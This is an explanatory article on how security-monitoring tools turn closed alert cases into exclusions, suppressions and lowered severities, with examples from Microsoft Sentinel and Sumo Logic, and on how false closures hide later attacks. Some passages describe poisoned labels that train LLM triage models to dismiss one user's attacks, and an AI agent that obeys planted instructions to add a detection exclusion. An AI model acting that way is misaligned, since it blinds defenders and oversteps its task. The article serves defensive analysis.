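# Suppression and Tuning Rules That Security Agents Derive from Closed Cases

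## How a closed case becomes a lasting rule

Security monitoring products record how past alerts ended, and some use those records to determine which alerts to raise next. Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) investigate the alerts. Their main tool is usually a security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects logs from computers, accounts and networks and checks them against detection rules, stored conditions that trigger an alert when an event matches them. Many organisations also run an extended detection and response product (XDR), which combines detections from endpoints, identities, email and cloud services and can act on them, for example by disconnecting a laptop from the network.

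Very few of these alerts come from a successful attack. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day in one real SOC and traced about 0.01% of them to true attacks. Teams therefore tune their systems to raise fewer alerts, and software now does part of the tuning. A derived rule is a change that software proposes or applies based on past verdicts, such as excluding an account from a detection rule, silencing a class of alerts or lowering a severity. If some of those verdicts were false, the change can hide a later attack for as long as it stays in force. The activity missed during that time is a standing blind spot.

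### From one alert to a derived rule

For example, a company's SIEM may have a detection rule for accounts that sign in from an address they have never used before. When a service account called svc-backup signs in from 10.0.0.8 for the first time, at 2:10 a.m., the SIEM raises an alert that names two entities, the account and the address. (An entity is any user, host, address, file or other object named in an alert.) The system opens a case, which is the record of the investigation. An analyst looks up the address, finds that the backup server moved last week, and confirms the move with the server's owner. She closes the case and records a disposition, which is the verdict on what the alert turned out to be. Microsoft made the closing reason compulsory in Sentinel, its SIEM, and gave tuning out false positives as one of the purposes.

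So far her verdict has affected one case. Now software collects the cases that this detection rule produced over the last three months, keeps those with a harmless verdict, and counts the values they share. Fourteen of the fifteen harmless cases involve the account svc-backup, but the addresses vary because the backup software runs on several machines. The software writes the condition "the account is svc-backup" and either proposes it to an engineer as a change to the detection rule or applies it directly. Once the condition is in effect, new sign-ins by svc-backup don't raise this alert, so nobody looks up the address or asks the owner. An intruder who steals the account's password can then sign in from anywhere without raising the alert.

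Every closure in the example was correct, but the derived rule still covers more than anyone checked. Each verdict relied on the specific machine, the night and the owner's confirmation, while the rule's condition keeps only the field that the cases had in common. If an attacker had been behind some of the fifteen sign-ins and got them closed as harmless, the condition would also contain a value that suits the attacker.

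Some products need far fewer than fifteen cases. WithSecure's *Closed Resolutions for Broad Context Detections* describes a scheme in which a single "False Positive" verdict can lead the system to close identical cases automatically from then on. If harmless activity varies slightly each time, an analyst can instead choose "Accepted Behavior" and use wildcards to generalise the file paths and command lines. The system does not close a case automatically if an earlier case of the same kind was resolved as a real incident. This protects against an attack that someone has already recognised, but not one whose first instance was wrongly judged harmless.

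### Exclusions, suppressions and threshold changes

An exclusion is a condition added to a detection rule so that matching events no longer raise an alert. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) reproduces a small real example from Sigma, a public format for detection rules. The rule raises an alert when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows, such as those of the Defender antivirus. Upgrades to Defender remove and re-create its tasks, so every upgrade raised an alert. The maintainer added a filter for account names that end in a dollar sign, which marks machine accounts, and changed the rule's condition from "selection" to "selection and not filter". Deletions by machine accounts remain in the logs, where a search will find them, but they no longer raise an alert, so there is no case and no closed record for a reviewer to sample.

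Small wording errors can change which events an exclusion covers. Microsoft's guide to handling false positives in Sentinel gives a filter meant to exclude events only when a particular address and a particular user appear together. As printed, the filter keeps an event only if both the address and the user differ from those specified, so it drops every event involving either one. An engineer who copies it will exclude more events than she intended.

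Suppression is a separate rule that hides, archives or closes matching alerts after the system has raised them. Suppose a scanner tests the company's servers every Tuesday and sets off the same alert each time. In Sentinel, an analyst can create an automation rule that closes those incidents (Sentinel's word for cases) on arrival. The closed incidents stay on record with a reason and a comment, and according to Microsoft the rule expires after 24 hours unless the analyst sets a later date. Defender, Microsoft's XDR product, offers a choice between resolving an alert and hiding it. According to Armor's customer instructions, resolved alerts still appear in the resolved part of the queue and on the device's timeline, while hidden alerts don't appear in the portal. Built-in tuning rules that became active by default in February 2026 added a third treatment. itelio's *New built in alert tuning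 rules for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* describes how some of these rules turn an alert into a "behavior" record, which creates no incident and stays out of the queue but can still be looked up.

A threshold change alters the severity, count or score required to raise an alert or open a case. If a detection rule that raised an alert after five failed passwords in ten minutes is changed to require twenty, an attacker who stops at fifteen does not trigger it, although the failed logins remain in the logs. If the change instead lowers an alert's severity below medium, the alert is still created, but nobody will read it in a SOC that opens cases only for medium severity and above. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant in which each user or host accumulates risk points and analysts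 see an alert only once the total crosses a threshold. Changing that threshold affects every user and every kind of behaviour that feeds the score, whereas the svc-backup exclusion affected only one account in one rule.

The best numbers on how long such changes last concern exclusions that people wrote by hand. Dhananjeyan and U traced nine years of revisions to the public Sigma rules and found that maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. They suggest this is because people usually review a detection rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would have prompted a review, but they did not measure this. Because the data come from a public repository rather than a company's own SIEM, the figures may not apply to rules that software derives, but the suggested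 mechanism probably does, since it depends only on the missing alerts, regardless of who wrote the exclusion.

### False positives and benign positives

The backup sign-in was a benign positive. The detection rule looks for sign-ins from new addresses, and this was a harmless one. If 10.0.0.8 had been a known address missing from the system's outdated list, the alert would have been a false positive. An analyst with a full queue closes both, but they call for different repairs. The benign positive is evidence that the rule works, while the false positive points to a fault in the rule's logic or data that can be fixed without reducing detection.

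Microsoft's guidance for Defender makes the same distinction. It advises analysts to ignore alerts about expected activity but to expect them again when real attackers do similar things, whereas false positives are alerts they generally do not want to see again. An answer on Microsoft's support site gives the example of someone who elevates their own access to deploy a legitimate change. Most organisations want to know about every elevation, including legitimate ones.

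If a tuning system files both false positives and benign positives under "not an attack", its evidence for suppression will be strongest for the detection rules that would catch an intruder with an administrator's password. Administrators elevate access, run remote tools and copy large amounts of data every week, and analysts rightly close the resulting alerts each time. Benign positives are also common enough to outweigh the other evidence. They made up 49% of the alerts that Yang and colleagues measured. In an in-depth study of 21 practitioners, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found that most of what SOC staff experience as false positives are true alarms with a legitimate explanation.

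Products differ in what they count as a false positive. Palo Alto Networks' *Resolution reasons for incidents and alerts* (2024) describes how Cortex XSIAM compares new incidents with those that analysts resolved as true or false positives, then adjusts the handling and scoring of the new ones based on that comparison. The product has separate reasons for security tests and known issues, but no standard reason for ordinary authorised administration. An analyst must therefore either create a custom reason or choose "False Positive", one of the two verdicts that affect future scores. WithSecure uses "False Positive" for both wrong detections and normal application behaviour.

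A separate label helps only to a limited extent. *ADR* (2026) describes a system for detecting threats from AI agents inside a company. The company's analysts marked 17% of the sessions they reviewed as true positives without malice, mostly from its own penetration testers. They marked another 49% as false positives, though many of these were cautious escalations of complicated but harmless sessions rather than strict errors. Verdicts can also change between products. In July 2022, a user on Microsoft's community forum reported that cases closed as benign positive in Sentinel appeared as true positives in parts of a linked cloud security product.

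### How a closure comes to be false

Wrong closures usually come from honest error. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model triaged alerts in two-day test runs and cut false positives from about 33 a day to about 3. It also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included part of an attack, which left 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detection stage had caught with no open alert. The model made these errors without anyone trying to fool it. A tuning system that treated those closures as correct would count the missed attacks as evidence for suppressing more alerts.

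The other sources involve an attacker, and the result is then a manipulated closure:

- An analyst believes a false explanation. The "owner" who confirms the odd sign-in may be the intruder, replying from the owner's mailbox.
- A triage agent, meaning an AI system that investigates alerts, reads text that the attacker planted in a log field or a file and reaches the wrong verdict. Researchers have tested such deceptions experimentally.
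- An insider, or someone with an analyst's stolen account, closes the case directly.

Attackers can also deceive automation that involves no analyst or AI agent. Microsoft describes an automated flow for travel alerts that marks an alert as legitimate travel and resolves it if the user has an out-of-office message on and isn't tagged high-risk. Anyone who controls the mailbox can turn on that message. *Incidents in Microsoft Sentinel Auto-Closing Without Automation Rules*, a support forum thread started by Santana Mariano (2024), describes a similar problem, in which Sentinel incidents, most of them about unfamiliar sign-ins, were closing themselves as benign positives. A moderator explained that this happens when the user's own action, such as completing a multi-factor login, dismisses the risk. An intruder who completed that login would presumably have the incident closed in the same way.

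### When closures retrain a model instead

Past verdicts can also change a system without producing any rule. In classifier retraining, developers train a model on alerts and their labels, which adjusts the numerical weights that determine its answers. CrowdStrike says that every triage, escalation and remediation action by its managed-service analysts trains the models behind Charlotte AI, its triage agent. The analysts also score the agent's decisions to correct errors and detect drift. CrowdStrike reports 98% triage accuracy, defined as agreement with those same analysts. The scoring should catch an agent that departs from expert judgment, but if an attacker had fooled the analysts too, an agent that repeated their mistake would count as accurate.

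*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) tested what false labels do to such a model. Karlsen and Eilertsen built 1,000 synthetic alerts about suspicious processes, 850 benign and 150 malicious, and fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, on them. They then trained fresh copies on the same data plus 100 malicious alerts about a user called Alice, which they labelled benign.

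| Training | Overall accuracy (Llama / Qwen) | Malicious Alice alerts dismissed (Llama / Qwen) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.0% / 17.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Clean labels | 96% / 86% | 20% / 71% |
| With 100 false labels | 82.7% / 82.7% | 100% / 100% |

A team that compared the poisoned model only with the untrained one would see a large improvement and might well adopt it. The experiment is weaker evidence for a blind spot confined to one user. The untrained Qwen model scored 17.3% and the poisoned models scored 82.7%, which add up to exactly 100%. These scores would be expected on a single test set if the untrained model called every alert malicious and the poisoned models called every alert benign. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report a separate error rate for malicious alerts about other users, so the poisoned models may have dismissed those too. The researchers also acknowledge that the alerts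 were far simpler and more uniform than real ones.

The experiment shows that a rule a model learns in training leaves little to inspect. A reviewer can search a list of exclusions for "Alice", see who approved the entry and when, switch it off, and run the original detection rule over the stored logs to find activity the exclusion hid. A model's weights contain no such entry, so a tester who does not already suspect Alice has to try one name after another. Repairing the model requires finding the false labels, removing them and training again.

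A readable document that an agent follows is a middle ground between a rule and a set of weights. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) had a language model study 100 past alerts of one type, along with the analysts' verdicts, and write a "skill" that an agent uses to close alerts. Each skill contains principles, triage steps and edge cases in at most a few thousand words, and operators can read and edit it. In one run, adding a passage about trusted local software raised accuracy from 0.56 to 0.86 but made the agent dismiss two of the eight real threats in the sample. The system does not deploy such skills, because it requires a skill to escalate every alert the analysts escalated. On later alerts, the finished skills still caught every threat in three of four alert types and 81% of threats in the fourth.

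That safeguard treats the analysts' verdicts as correct. An attack that an analyst closed as harmless enters the sample as a benign alert, and a skill that dismisses it gets a better score. Chen and colleagues state that they assume nobody has manipulated the labels. Once a skill is in use, people check samples of the alerts it has closed, and any missed threat triggers a rebuild of the skill from recent records. The check can expose an old false closure if the checker investigates further than the first analyst did.

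### When a hijacked agent writes the rule

An attacker may also bypass the closed cases. Suppose an AI agent has permission to edit detection rules, and a document it reads contains hidden instructions to exclude svc-backup. If the agent obeys, the company ends up with the same exclusion as before, but this time the agent has acted outside its task. An investigator can find the planted text, compare the agent's actions with its assignment, and see that no closed case supports the rule. Fixing the problem means deleting the rule, cutting the agent's permissions and reviewing everything else it did while under the attacker's influence.

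When a derived rule rests on manipulated closures, the tuning software has still worked as designed. It counted real records, found a real pattern and wrote the condition that the pattern supports. The approval, if there was one, followed procedure, and an audit of the software would find nothing wrong. Only the explanations recorded in the closed cases are false, so an investigator has to reopen the cases and test those explanations against evidence that the attacker could not have supplied, such as a phone call to the owner of the backup server. If someone deletes the rule but leaves the false dispositions in the record, the software can find the same pattern on its next run and propose the same exclusion again.

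## Microsoft Sentinel: exclusions recommended from false-positive closures

Microsoft Sentinel has a feature that works much like the imaginary software that excluded svc-backup. romarsia (2021) introduced it in *Detection tuning* on Microsoft's Sentinel blog, noting that tuning can take up to 60% of the time needed to create a new detection. The stated aim was to automate the reasoning of detection engineers, who write and maintain the rules. Finding what a rule's false positives have in common is easy when each alert has one entity and harder when it has several.

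### From closed incident to edited query

A scheduled detection rule in Sentinel (Microsoft's name is "analytics rule") is a stored query that runs over the logs at a fixed interval. If the query returns more results than a set number, Sentinel raises an alert and, by default, opens an incident. Once analysts have closed some of these incidents, a recommendation develops as follows:

1. Once an hour, Sentinel generates recommendations. It looks for entities that correlate highly with the incidents analysts closed as false positives. Microsoft gives 14 days as the time frame for these insights.
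2. If there is a recommendation, a lightbulb icon appears beside the rule in the list of rules.
3. An engineer opens the rule for editing. Below the query she sees the suggested entity, along with the numbers of incidents that analysts closed as true and false positives.
4. She selects the plus sign next to the entity, and Sentinel adds a line to the query that excludes it from future runs of this rule.

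The engineer can click on the incident statistics to open the log query that produced them. Microsoft describes no such link for the recommended exclusions, which come from its machine-learning models, and doesn't document the correlation or minimum number of closures required. The pane also recommends only entities, such as an address or a user, so it can't suggest excluding an address only on Tuesday nights or a user only during a migration.

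In April 2026, almost four and a half years after romarsia's post, Microsoft's documentation still labeled the feature a preview, meaning it had not yet been released for general use. Microsoft's table of Sentinel features also lists analytics "Recommendations" as a public preview, whereas automation rules are generally available.

Microsoft will stop supporting Sentinel in the Azure portal after March 31, 2027, and is moving customers to the Defender portal. In its transition guide, Microsoft promises that analytics rules will work as before, but the section on those rules doesn't mention tuning recommendations. Microsoft now prefers custom detections, a different rule type, for new rules. Kumar, Pena and colleagues (2026) write in *Detection and automation, reimagined* that existing analytics rules will keep running, and they still recommend analytics rules for firewall logs. Microsoft's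 example of a tuning recommendation uses a firewall rule.

### Seven incidents and one address

The example starts from a ready-made rule for Palo Alto firewalls, listed in the catalogue as *Palo Alto - possible internal to external port scanning* with low severity. The rule finds internal machines with ten or more abruptly reset connections to outside servers, which can mean that someone is trying one port after another to find an open one.

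In romarsia's example, the rule produced seven incidents in 14 days. Analysts closed five as true positives and two as false positives, and Sentinel recommended excluding the address 122.168.0.1, which the organisation uses for port scanning. (The address lies outside the ranges reserved for private networks, so it is probably a placeholder.)

Two false-positive closures were therefore enough for Sentinel to recommend an exclusion. A weekly scan would produce two incidents in a 14-day window, so both may come from the same recurring job, and two observations are weak statistical evidence anyway. The five true positives didn't prevent the recommendation, presumably because they involved other machines, though the post doesn't identify them. If two closures are generally enough, an attacker who wants an exclusion needs two scans within 14 days and an analyst who will close both as false positives.

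The label is also odd. Microsoft's documentation lists "Benign Positive – suspicious but expected" among Sentinel's options for closing an incident, along with two kinds of false positive, one for incorrect alert logic and one for incorrect data. An authorised scanner belongs under the benign option, because the rule is meant to detect port scans and it detected one. But Microsoft ties the recommendations to incidents closed as false positives, so an analyst who picked the more accurate label might never have seen the lightbulb.

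The recorded reason is a bigger problem. That the organisation uses this address for port scanning is a fact about the machine, and it would be just as true if an intruder had taken over the machine and run the two scans. To tell the cases apart, an analyst would have to check whether someone had scheduled a scan for that hour and those targets. The post mentions no such check. Even if the analyst made one, its result would not carry over into the exclusion, which in the form Microsoft documents for such exceptions would look roughly like this:

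```
| where SourceIP !in ('122.168.0.1')
```

An engineer who knew that the scanner ran only between one and three in the morning could write a narrower line by hand:

```
| where not(SourceIP == '122.168.0.1' and hourofday(TimeGenerated) between (1 .. 2))
```

With this version, a scan at noon would still raise an alert. An intruder could still avoid detection by scanning at two in the morning, but would first have to learn the schedule.

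### What the engineer can check before clicking

Excluding the scanner is an ordinary decision. *Potential Network Scan Detected*, from the competing SIEM vendor Elastic, also advises creating exceptions for the addresses of authorised scanning tools. An engineer would probably have written the same exclusion without a recommendation. It affects one address in one detection rule, so other rules can still raise alerts about the scanner, and the port-scan rule still covers every other machine. A team without a convenient way to remove the noise might switch off the whole rule and lose the five true positives too.

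A person also has to make the change, and they need write permission on the workspace, which the Sentinel Contributor role provides. In many teams, the engineers who edit rules are not the analysts who close incidents, so a second person has a chance to question the closures. To do so, the engineer has to open the incidents, because the pane shows an address and some counts but not the analysts' reasons.

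Microsoft's instructions for the feature don't include a second approval. Practical 365, a site for administrators of Microsoft products, recommends adding one by sending every exclusion through a deployment pipeline that holds it until at least one other person approves it. The site notes that Sentinel is the only Microsoft security product whose APIs are broad enough to make this practical.

Engineers can also check a rule by running a simulation in the rule editor. According to Microsoft's *Create a custom analytics rule from scratch*, the simulation graphs how many results the query would have returned in its last 50 scheduled runs, and the engineer can rerun it after each edit. In romarsia's example, the graph changed visibly once the scanner's events were removed.

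The graph shows her a count of events, which would drop in the same way if the missing events came from an intruder. It covers 50 runs, which is 50 days for a daily rule, about two days for an hourly one and just over four hours for a rule that runs every five minutes. With an hourly rule, the incidents behind the recommendation may be too old to appear. A better test is to reverse the filter and run the query in the log search, so that it returns only the events the exclusion would hide. She can then compare their times and targets with the scanner's schedule. romarsia advises testing recommendations in general, but treats this one as straightforward because the address was already known.

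### After the exclusion takes effect

Suppose analysts close the two scanner incidents on 3 and 10 March, and an engineer accepts the recommended exclusion on 11 March. By 25 March both closures have dropped out of the 14-day window, but the exclusion based on them is still in the query. Microsoft describes such exceptions as permanent.

In June an intruder takes over the scanning server and uses it to look for open ports. The firewall logs the resets, but the exclusion keeps Sentinel from opening an incident, so no analyst can record a true positive for 122.168.0.1 under this rule. The recommendations depend on dispositions, and the exclusion prevents new ones that could contradict it.

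Other safeguards in Sentinel fail for the same reason. One setting reopens a closed incident when a new alert belongs to it, but here no new alert arrives. Another pane in the rule editor lists the four entities that appear most often in the rule's alerts, so an excluded address cannot appear there. The rule's recorded false positives even fall from two in seven incidents to none, as they would have if both closures had been wrong.

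The exclusion can fail even if no one attacks the scanner. If the company retires the server and assigns its address to another machine, the exclusion will cover a machine whose scans no analyst has investigated.

Suppose an investigator learns in June that the scan on 3 March was an attack and changes the incident's classification to true positive. The line in the query contains an address but no incident number, so it doesn't show that it was based on that closure. Microsoft documents recommendations to add exclusions but none to remove them, and the March incident would be far outside the window anyway, so the investigator has to think of checking the rule herself.

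The attack can still be discovered in other ways. A different detection rule may catch the intruder's next step, or a threat hunter (an analyst who searches logs without waiting for an alert) may notice the resets. An engineer may reread the query and ask why the address is there. The most reliable method is probably to rerun the reversed query every few months and have someone classify the results. This would bring back the evidence that the exclusion removed, but the SOC has to schedule the work itself.

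### Automation rules created from one incident

Microsoft also documents handling the scanner with an automation rule that closes matching incidents when they arrive. An analyst can create the rule from a single incident, without a recommendation, using a form that already has the incident's entities filled in as conditions.

| | Recommended exclusion | Automation rule from an incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
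| Evidence | Recent false-positive closures (two in the example) | One incident |
| Usual author | Detection engineer | Analyst |
| Reach | One entity in one detection rule | The incident's entities, or a wider condition, in one or more detection rules |
| Duration | Until someone edits the query | 24 hours by default |
| Record of later matches | Raw logs only | Raw logs, the alert, and a closed incident with a reason and comment |

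The automation rule can apply much more broadly. Microsoft suggests that the analyst might widen a condition from one address to its whole subnet, which could easily cover 256 addresses based on evidence about one. She can also add more detection rules to the same exception.

Anyone who reviews the exception later can use the incident record to spot changes, such as forty incidents in a single night from a scanner that normally causes one a week. The verdicts on those forty incidents are of little use, though, because Sentinel filled in a closing reason that the analyst had chosen in advance, and nobody investigated.

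The expiry date is the better protection. After the exception expires, the next matching incident stays open until an analyst reviews it, and the analyst may reach a different verdict. In Microsoft's example, activity that is harmless during maintenance would be a real incident at any other time. The default 24-hour exception suits a weekly scanner poorly, because it ends six days before the next scan. An analyst who is tired of closing the same incident will probably choose a much later date, as *Handling false positives in Azure Sentinel* (Shezaf, 2021) advises readers to do when they want a permanent exception.

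An automation rule can also start applying to more incidents without anyone editing it. After a customer moves to the Defender portal, existing automation rules run on Defender's incidents as well as Sentinel's, unless they name a specific detection rule. Even a rule that names one can close too much, because Defender merges related alerts into a single incident. An incident that contains the harmless scanner alert could also contain an alert about stolen credentials, and a rule written to close the first could close both. Microsoft warns that merging may pass unexpected data to automation and advises customers to review their rules after the move. The shortcut for creating a rule from an incident exists only in the Azure portal, so Defender users have to build the rule from scratch or use Defender's alert tuning, which now also covers Sentinel alerts.

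Automation rules may also influence which exclusions Sentinel recommends. An automation rule can close every scanner incident as a false positive, and the tuning feature looks for entities in incidents with that classification. Microsoft does not specify whether automatic closures count as evidence for a recommendation. If they do, one analyst's judgement about one incident could produce a series of automatic closures within days, and an engineer could then see a seemingly well-supported recommendation to exclude the scanner's address permanently.

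## Sumo Logic Insight Trainer: severities lowered from past resolutions

A tuning recommendation in Sentinel removes one entity from one detection rule. Insight Trainer, a dashboard that Sumo Logic added to its Cloud SIEM product in May 2023, can also recommend lowering a rule's severity, which affects every user and machine the rule covers. The rule still matches the same events, but each match counts for less towards opening a case, so lowering the severity is a threshold change. According to Sumo Logic's *2023 Release Notes Archive* (2023), the aim is to reduce false positives without compromising true positives.

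### How signals add up to a case

When an event matches a detection rule, Cloud SIEM creates a signal, which names an entity and has a severity from 0 to 10. Analysts don't investigate most signals individually. Sumo Logic's *Introduction to Cloud SIEM for Analysts* gives an example in which 52,000 records produced 4,000 signals and one insight, Sumo Logic's word for a case.

Cloud SIEM opens an insight when an entity's activity score exceeds a threshold, which is 12 by default. According to Sumo Logic's *Insight Generation Process*, the score is the sum of the severities of the unique signals on that entity over the previous 14 days. Signals with the same name count once, so ten identical signals about password guessing on one server add only as much as one. After opening an insight, the system resets the entity's score to 0.

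The introduction for analysts also says in one place that a score of "at least 12" is enough. This is probably a mistake, because Sumo Logic's *Set Insight Generation Window and Threshold* says the score must exceed 12 and gives 13 as its example. Customers can change both the threshold and the 14-day window.

### One point off one rule

Suppose an intruder steals the password of an employee in the accounts department. He signs in from a network she has never used, gives a malicious application access to her mailbox, and sets up a rule that forwards her mail. Cloud SIEM has built-in detection rules for all of these steps. With invented severities, her score looks like this before and after an engineer lowers the sign-in rule by a point:

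| Signal on the employee's account | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-in from a new network | 5 | 4 |
| Consent to an application | 4 | 4 |
| New forwarding rule | 4 | 4 |
| Activity score | 13 | 12 |
| Insight opened? | Yes | No |

The engineer may have lowered the severity because five travelling salespeople kept causing false positives. The accounts employee never travels and appeared in none of those cases, but the attack on her account no longer opens an insight, and neither would the same attack on anyone else in the company. If the engineer had instead excluded the five salespeople from the sign-in rule, the accounts employee's score would still have reached 13.

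Sumo Logic's *Entity Criticality* describes a setting that adds points to every signal on a chosen entity, such as an executive's laptop. With three extra points per signal, the attack would score 21 even with the lowered severities. On an account without this setting, a fourth signal within the 14 days would also open the insight, but the intruder might have been reading the mail for a week by then.

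If the rule contributes one signal to each insight, a one-point cut removes only the insights that scored exactly 13. Some rules put a value from the event into the signal's name, so they can contribute several unique signals, and a cut to one of these rules can have a larger effect. Cuts to different rules also add up. If all three rules in the example lost a point, an attack that used to score 15 would drop to 12.

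A cut can also lower the priority of insights that still open. By default, a score of 13 gives an insight low severity, 14 or 15 medium, and 16 or more high. The SOC Analyst Agent, an optional AI agent, investigates insights automatically. Sumo Logic's *August 3rd, 2026* (2026) announced its general availability and a filter that excludes low-priority insights from its investigations. If a team excludes low-severity insights, an attack whose score drops from 14 to 13 still opens an insight, but the agent doesn't investigate it unless an analyst asks.

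### From resolutions to recommended severities

Once a week, Insight Trainer analyses the last 60 days of insights and the resolutions analysts gave them. Sumo Logic's *Improve Rules with Insight Trainer* lists four built-in resolutions: Duplicate, False Positive, No Action and Resolved, which is equivalent to a true positive. The analysis leaves out duplicates, insights that didn't come from the activity score, and insights involving rules whose severity varies from event to event. In Sumo Logic's example, 24 of 30 insights remain.

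The dashboard gives each rule a tunability score, and a score near 100 means that a few entities cause most of the rule's false positives. The engineer can click the score to see those entities and write a tuning expression for them, which is Sumo Logic's term for a condition added to a rule. For some rules, the dashboard also recommends a new severity and predicts how many of the unwanted insights would remain after the change.

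A person has to make the severity change. Sumo Logic's *Tailor a Global Rule* describes how to override a built-in rule's severity, and the instructions include no expiry date. The revert button next to the changed field restores only the original value, so an engineer who has lowered a rule from 5 to 4 and later to 3 can return to 5 with one click but must know to enter 4 by hand. After 60 days, the closures that led to the first reduction drop out of the data Insight Trainer uses, but the lower severity remains.

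To receive new recommendations from the dashboard every week, customers must make suggested adjustments at least once every two weeks. This also gives teams a reason to keep accepting changes and leaves them little time to reopen the underlying cases before changing a rule.

### An attack closed as a false positive

Sumo Logic keeps the details of its algorithm proprietary but has published its goals. The algorithm should preserve the number of true positives while minimising false positives and, if the customer chooses, "No Action" insights. Other things being equal, it recommends higher severities for rules that consistently contribute to true positives and lower severities for those that consistently contribute to false positives.

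The first two goals amount to roughly this problem:

```
choose rule severities that
  minimise the false-positive insights with a score above 12
  while keeping every resolved insight above 12
```

Suppose ten insights over 60 days all contained the three signals from the example and scored 13. Nine were harmless and one was the attack on the accounts employee. If the analyst closes the attack as Resolved, the algorithm can't remove the other nine, because all ten contain the same signals. Any severities that bring the nine below the threshold would bring the attack below it too.

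Suppose the analyst emails the employee, but an intruder controls her mailbox and sends a reassuring reply, so the analyst closes the insight as a false positive. The algorithm now has ten false positives to eliminate and no true positive to preserve. Lowering the severity of any one of the three rules by one point removes all ten. The dashboard would show a predicted fall from ten false positives to none, with no loss of true positives, and an engineer would have good reason to accept the change.

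In the example, one wrong closure makes the cut acceptable because the attack was the only true positive that depended on these rules. If analysts had correctly resolved another attack with the same three signals, that case would still block the cut. The danger is therefore greatest for rules that catch a rare kind of attack, which may produce one true positive in two months or none. Sumo Logic's real algorithm may weigh the goals against each other instead of treating the true-positive count as a strict limit. A wrong closure would then make a cut more likely but might not be enough to cause it.

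After the severity cut, the same attack scores 12 and opens no insight, so analysts cannot record a verdict against the change. Sentinel's exclusions have the same problem, but less evidence is lost here because the lowered rule still creates signals that contribute to insights on entities with higher scores. If analysts confirm enough of those insights as attacks, Insight Trainer may recommend raising the severity again.

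### Minimising "No Action" insights

An engineer can set the dashboard to minimise only false positives or both false positives and No Action insights. In the Insight Trainer instructions, No Action means a valid detection that needs no response because containment measures worked. Sumo Logic's *Manage Custom Insight Resolutions* defines it more vaguely, as something that might not be an incident but isn't a false positive. The same guide defines a false positive as legitimate activity, which would include the benign positives that Sentinel records separately.

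The containment definition makes the combined option risky. Suppose antivirus software deletes an intruder's first tool, and the analyst closes the insight as No Action because nothing is left to clean up. With the option on, this correct closure counts as a reason to lower the severities of the rules that detected the tool. If the intruder's second tool gets past the antivirus, the company depends on those rules to catch it.

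Sumo Logic recommends the option for customers who use "False Positive" and "No Action" interchangeably, though some of their "false positives" may be real attacks that other software stopped. A team that follows the containment definition has a good reason to leave the option off.

### The reported reductions

Sumo Logic ran Insight Trainer over hundreds of customers and reported that false positives fell by an average of 72% and No Action insights by 74%. On average, it recommended lowering the severity of six or seven rules per customer and raising it for one or none.

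These figures probably come from recalculating past insights with the recommended severities. Sumo Logic ran the algorithm over hundreds of customers but says only "several" had evaluated the product over the preceding two months. The figures measure how many insights with unwanted labels would disappear, but those labels may be wrong. If someone had wrongly closed an attack as a false positive, its disappearance would improve the 72%. Sumo Logic gives no figure for true positives lost.

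A better test would be to have investigators reinvestigate a sample of the removed insights without seeing the original resolutions. Sumo Logic could also replay known attacks with the old and new severities and count how many still scored above 12. The replay would measure the combined effect of lowering the severities of six or seven rules at once, which matters for an attack that triggers several of them.

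A detection engineer at a financial services company told Sumo Logic that changing a severity by one point can cut a rule's false positives by 60%. If that rule contributed one signal to each insight, 60% of its false-positive insights must have scored exactly 13, just above the threshold. The same change would also remove the insight for any real attack that scored 13 with the help of that rule.

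### Unrealistic resolutions and noisy entities

Sumo Logic warns that Insight Trainer needs a balanced mix of resolutions. The data can become unbalanced if analysts assign resolutions unrealistically, for example by closing everything as a false positive. The interface makes this easy because a user can select up to 5,000 insights and close them in one action, according to Sumo Logic's *About the Insight UI*. This helps analysts clear a backlog, but it would also help an intruder using an analyst's account.

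A check for balance would catch mass closure but not one manipulated case. In Sumo Logic's example with 24 eligible insights, one wrong label would be about 4% of the data and would not stand out. Sumo Logic also recommends standard definitions and training for common situations such as administrator activity and penetration tests. That should make labels more consistent, but an analyst who believes a false explanation can follow the definitions and still choose the wrong label.

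Wrong labels may also come from the SOC Analyst Agent. Sumo Logic's *SOC Analyst Agent* states that the agent doesn't learn from past investigations. The agent gives a verdict of malicious, suspicious or benign, which is separate from the resolution and which analysts can override. In Sumo Logic's own SOC, the agent triages every tier-one alert, and the median triage time fell from 28 minutes to 3. If analysts routinely accept benign verdicts and close the alerts as false positives, the agent's mistakes will still enter Insight Trainer's data.

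Sumo Logic advises engineers to write tuning expressions for noisy entities before adjusting severities. It says a few entities often cause many of the unwanted insights, so dealing with them brings a longer-lasting reduction. This order is also safer for everyone else, because excluding five salespeople from the sign-in rule leaves its severity unchanged for the rest of the company. It also limits the effect of one false closure. A single attack on the accounts employee wouldn't make her a dominant source of false positives, so the dashboard would be unlikely to suggest excluding her.

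Sheck (2024), in *Rule tuning*, warns that a simple mistake in a tuning expression applied to all rules could prevent every signal, "blinding the SIEM". Engineers can limit the damage from an error by applying an expression only to selected rules, an option described in Sumo Logic's *Rule Tuning Expressions*.

The advice is hard to follow when the noisy entities keep changing. The financial services engineer explained that automation in Amazon's cloud uses short-lived service accounts, which make many changes quickly and then disappear. By the time someone writes an expression for one account, the automation may be using another, so the engineer considered severity changes a key remedy. But an intruder who steals the automation's credentials may also make many changes quickly, and lower severities would make that activity less likely to open an insight.

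An engineer could instead look for a stable feature of the automation. Sheck does this for Git, whose update checks use a differently named temporary file each time. He excludes any command line containing "git-for-windows" or "gitforwindows" from the rule for unusual downloads. This exempts the updates without affecting other commands, although an attacker could put the same text into a malicious command.

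### Looking for attacks below the threshold

Cloud SIEM stores all signals, including those from rules with lowered severities, in a searchable index for two years. Sheck uses the index to check which past signals a new tuning expression would have removed, and a reviewer could adapt this method to check lowered severities. The reviewer would recalculate scores with the old severities, adding up those of each entity's unique signals over 14-day periods, and list the entities that would have scored above 12 but never had an insight.

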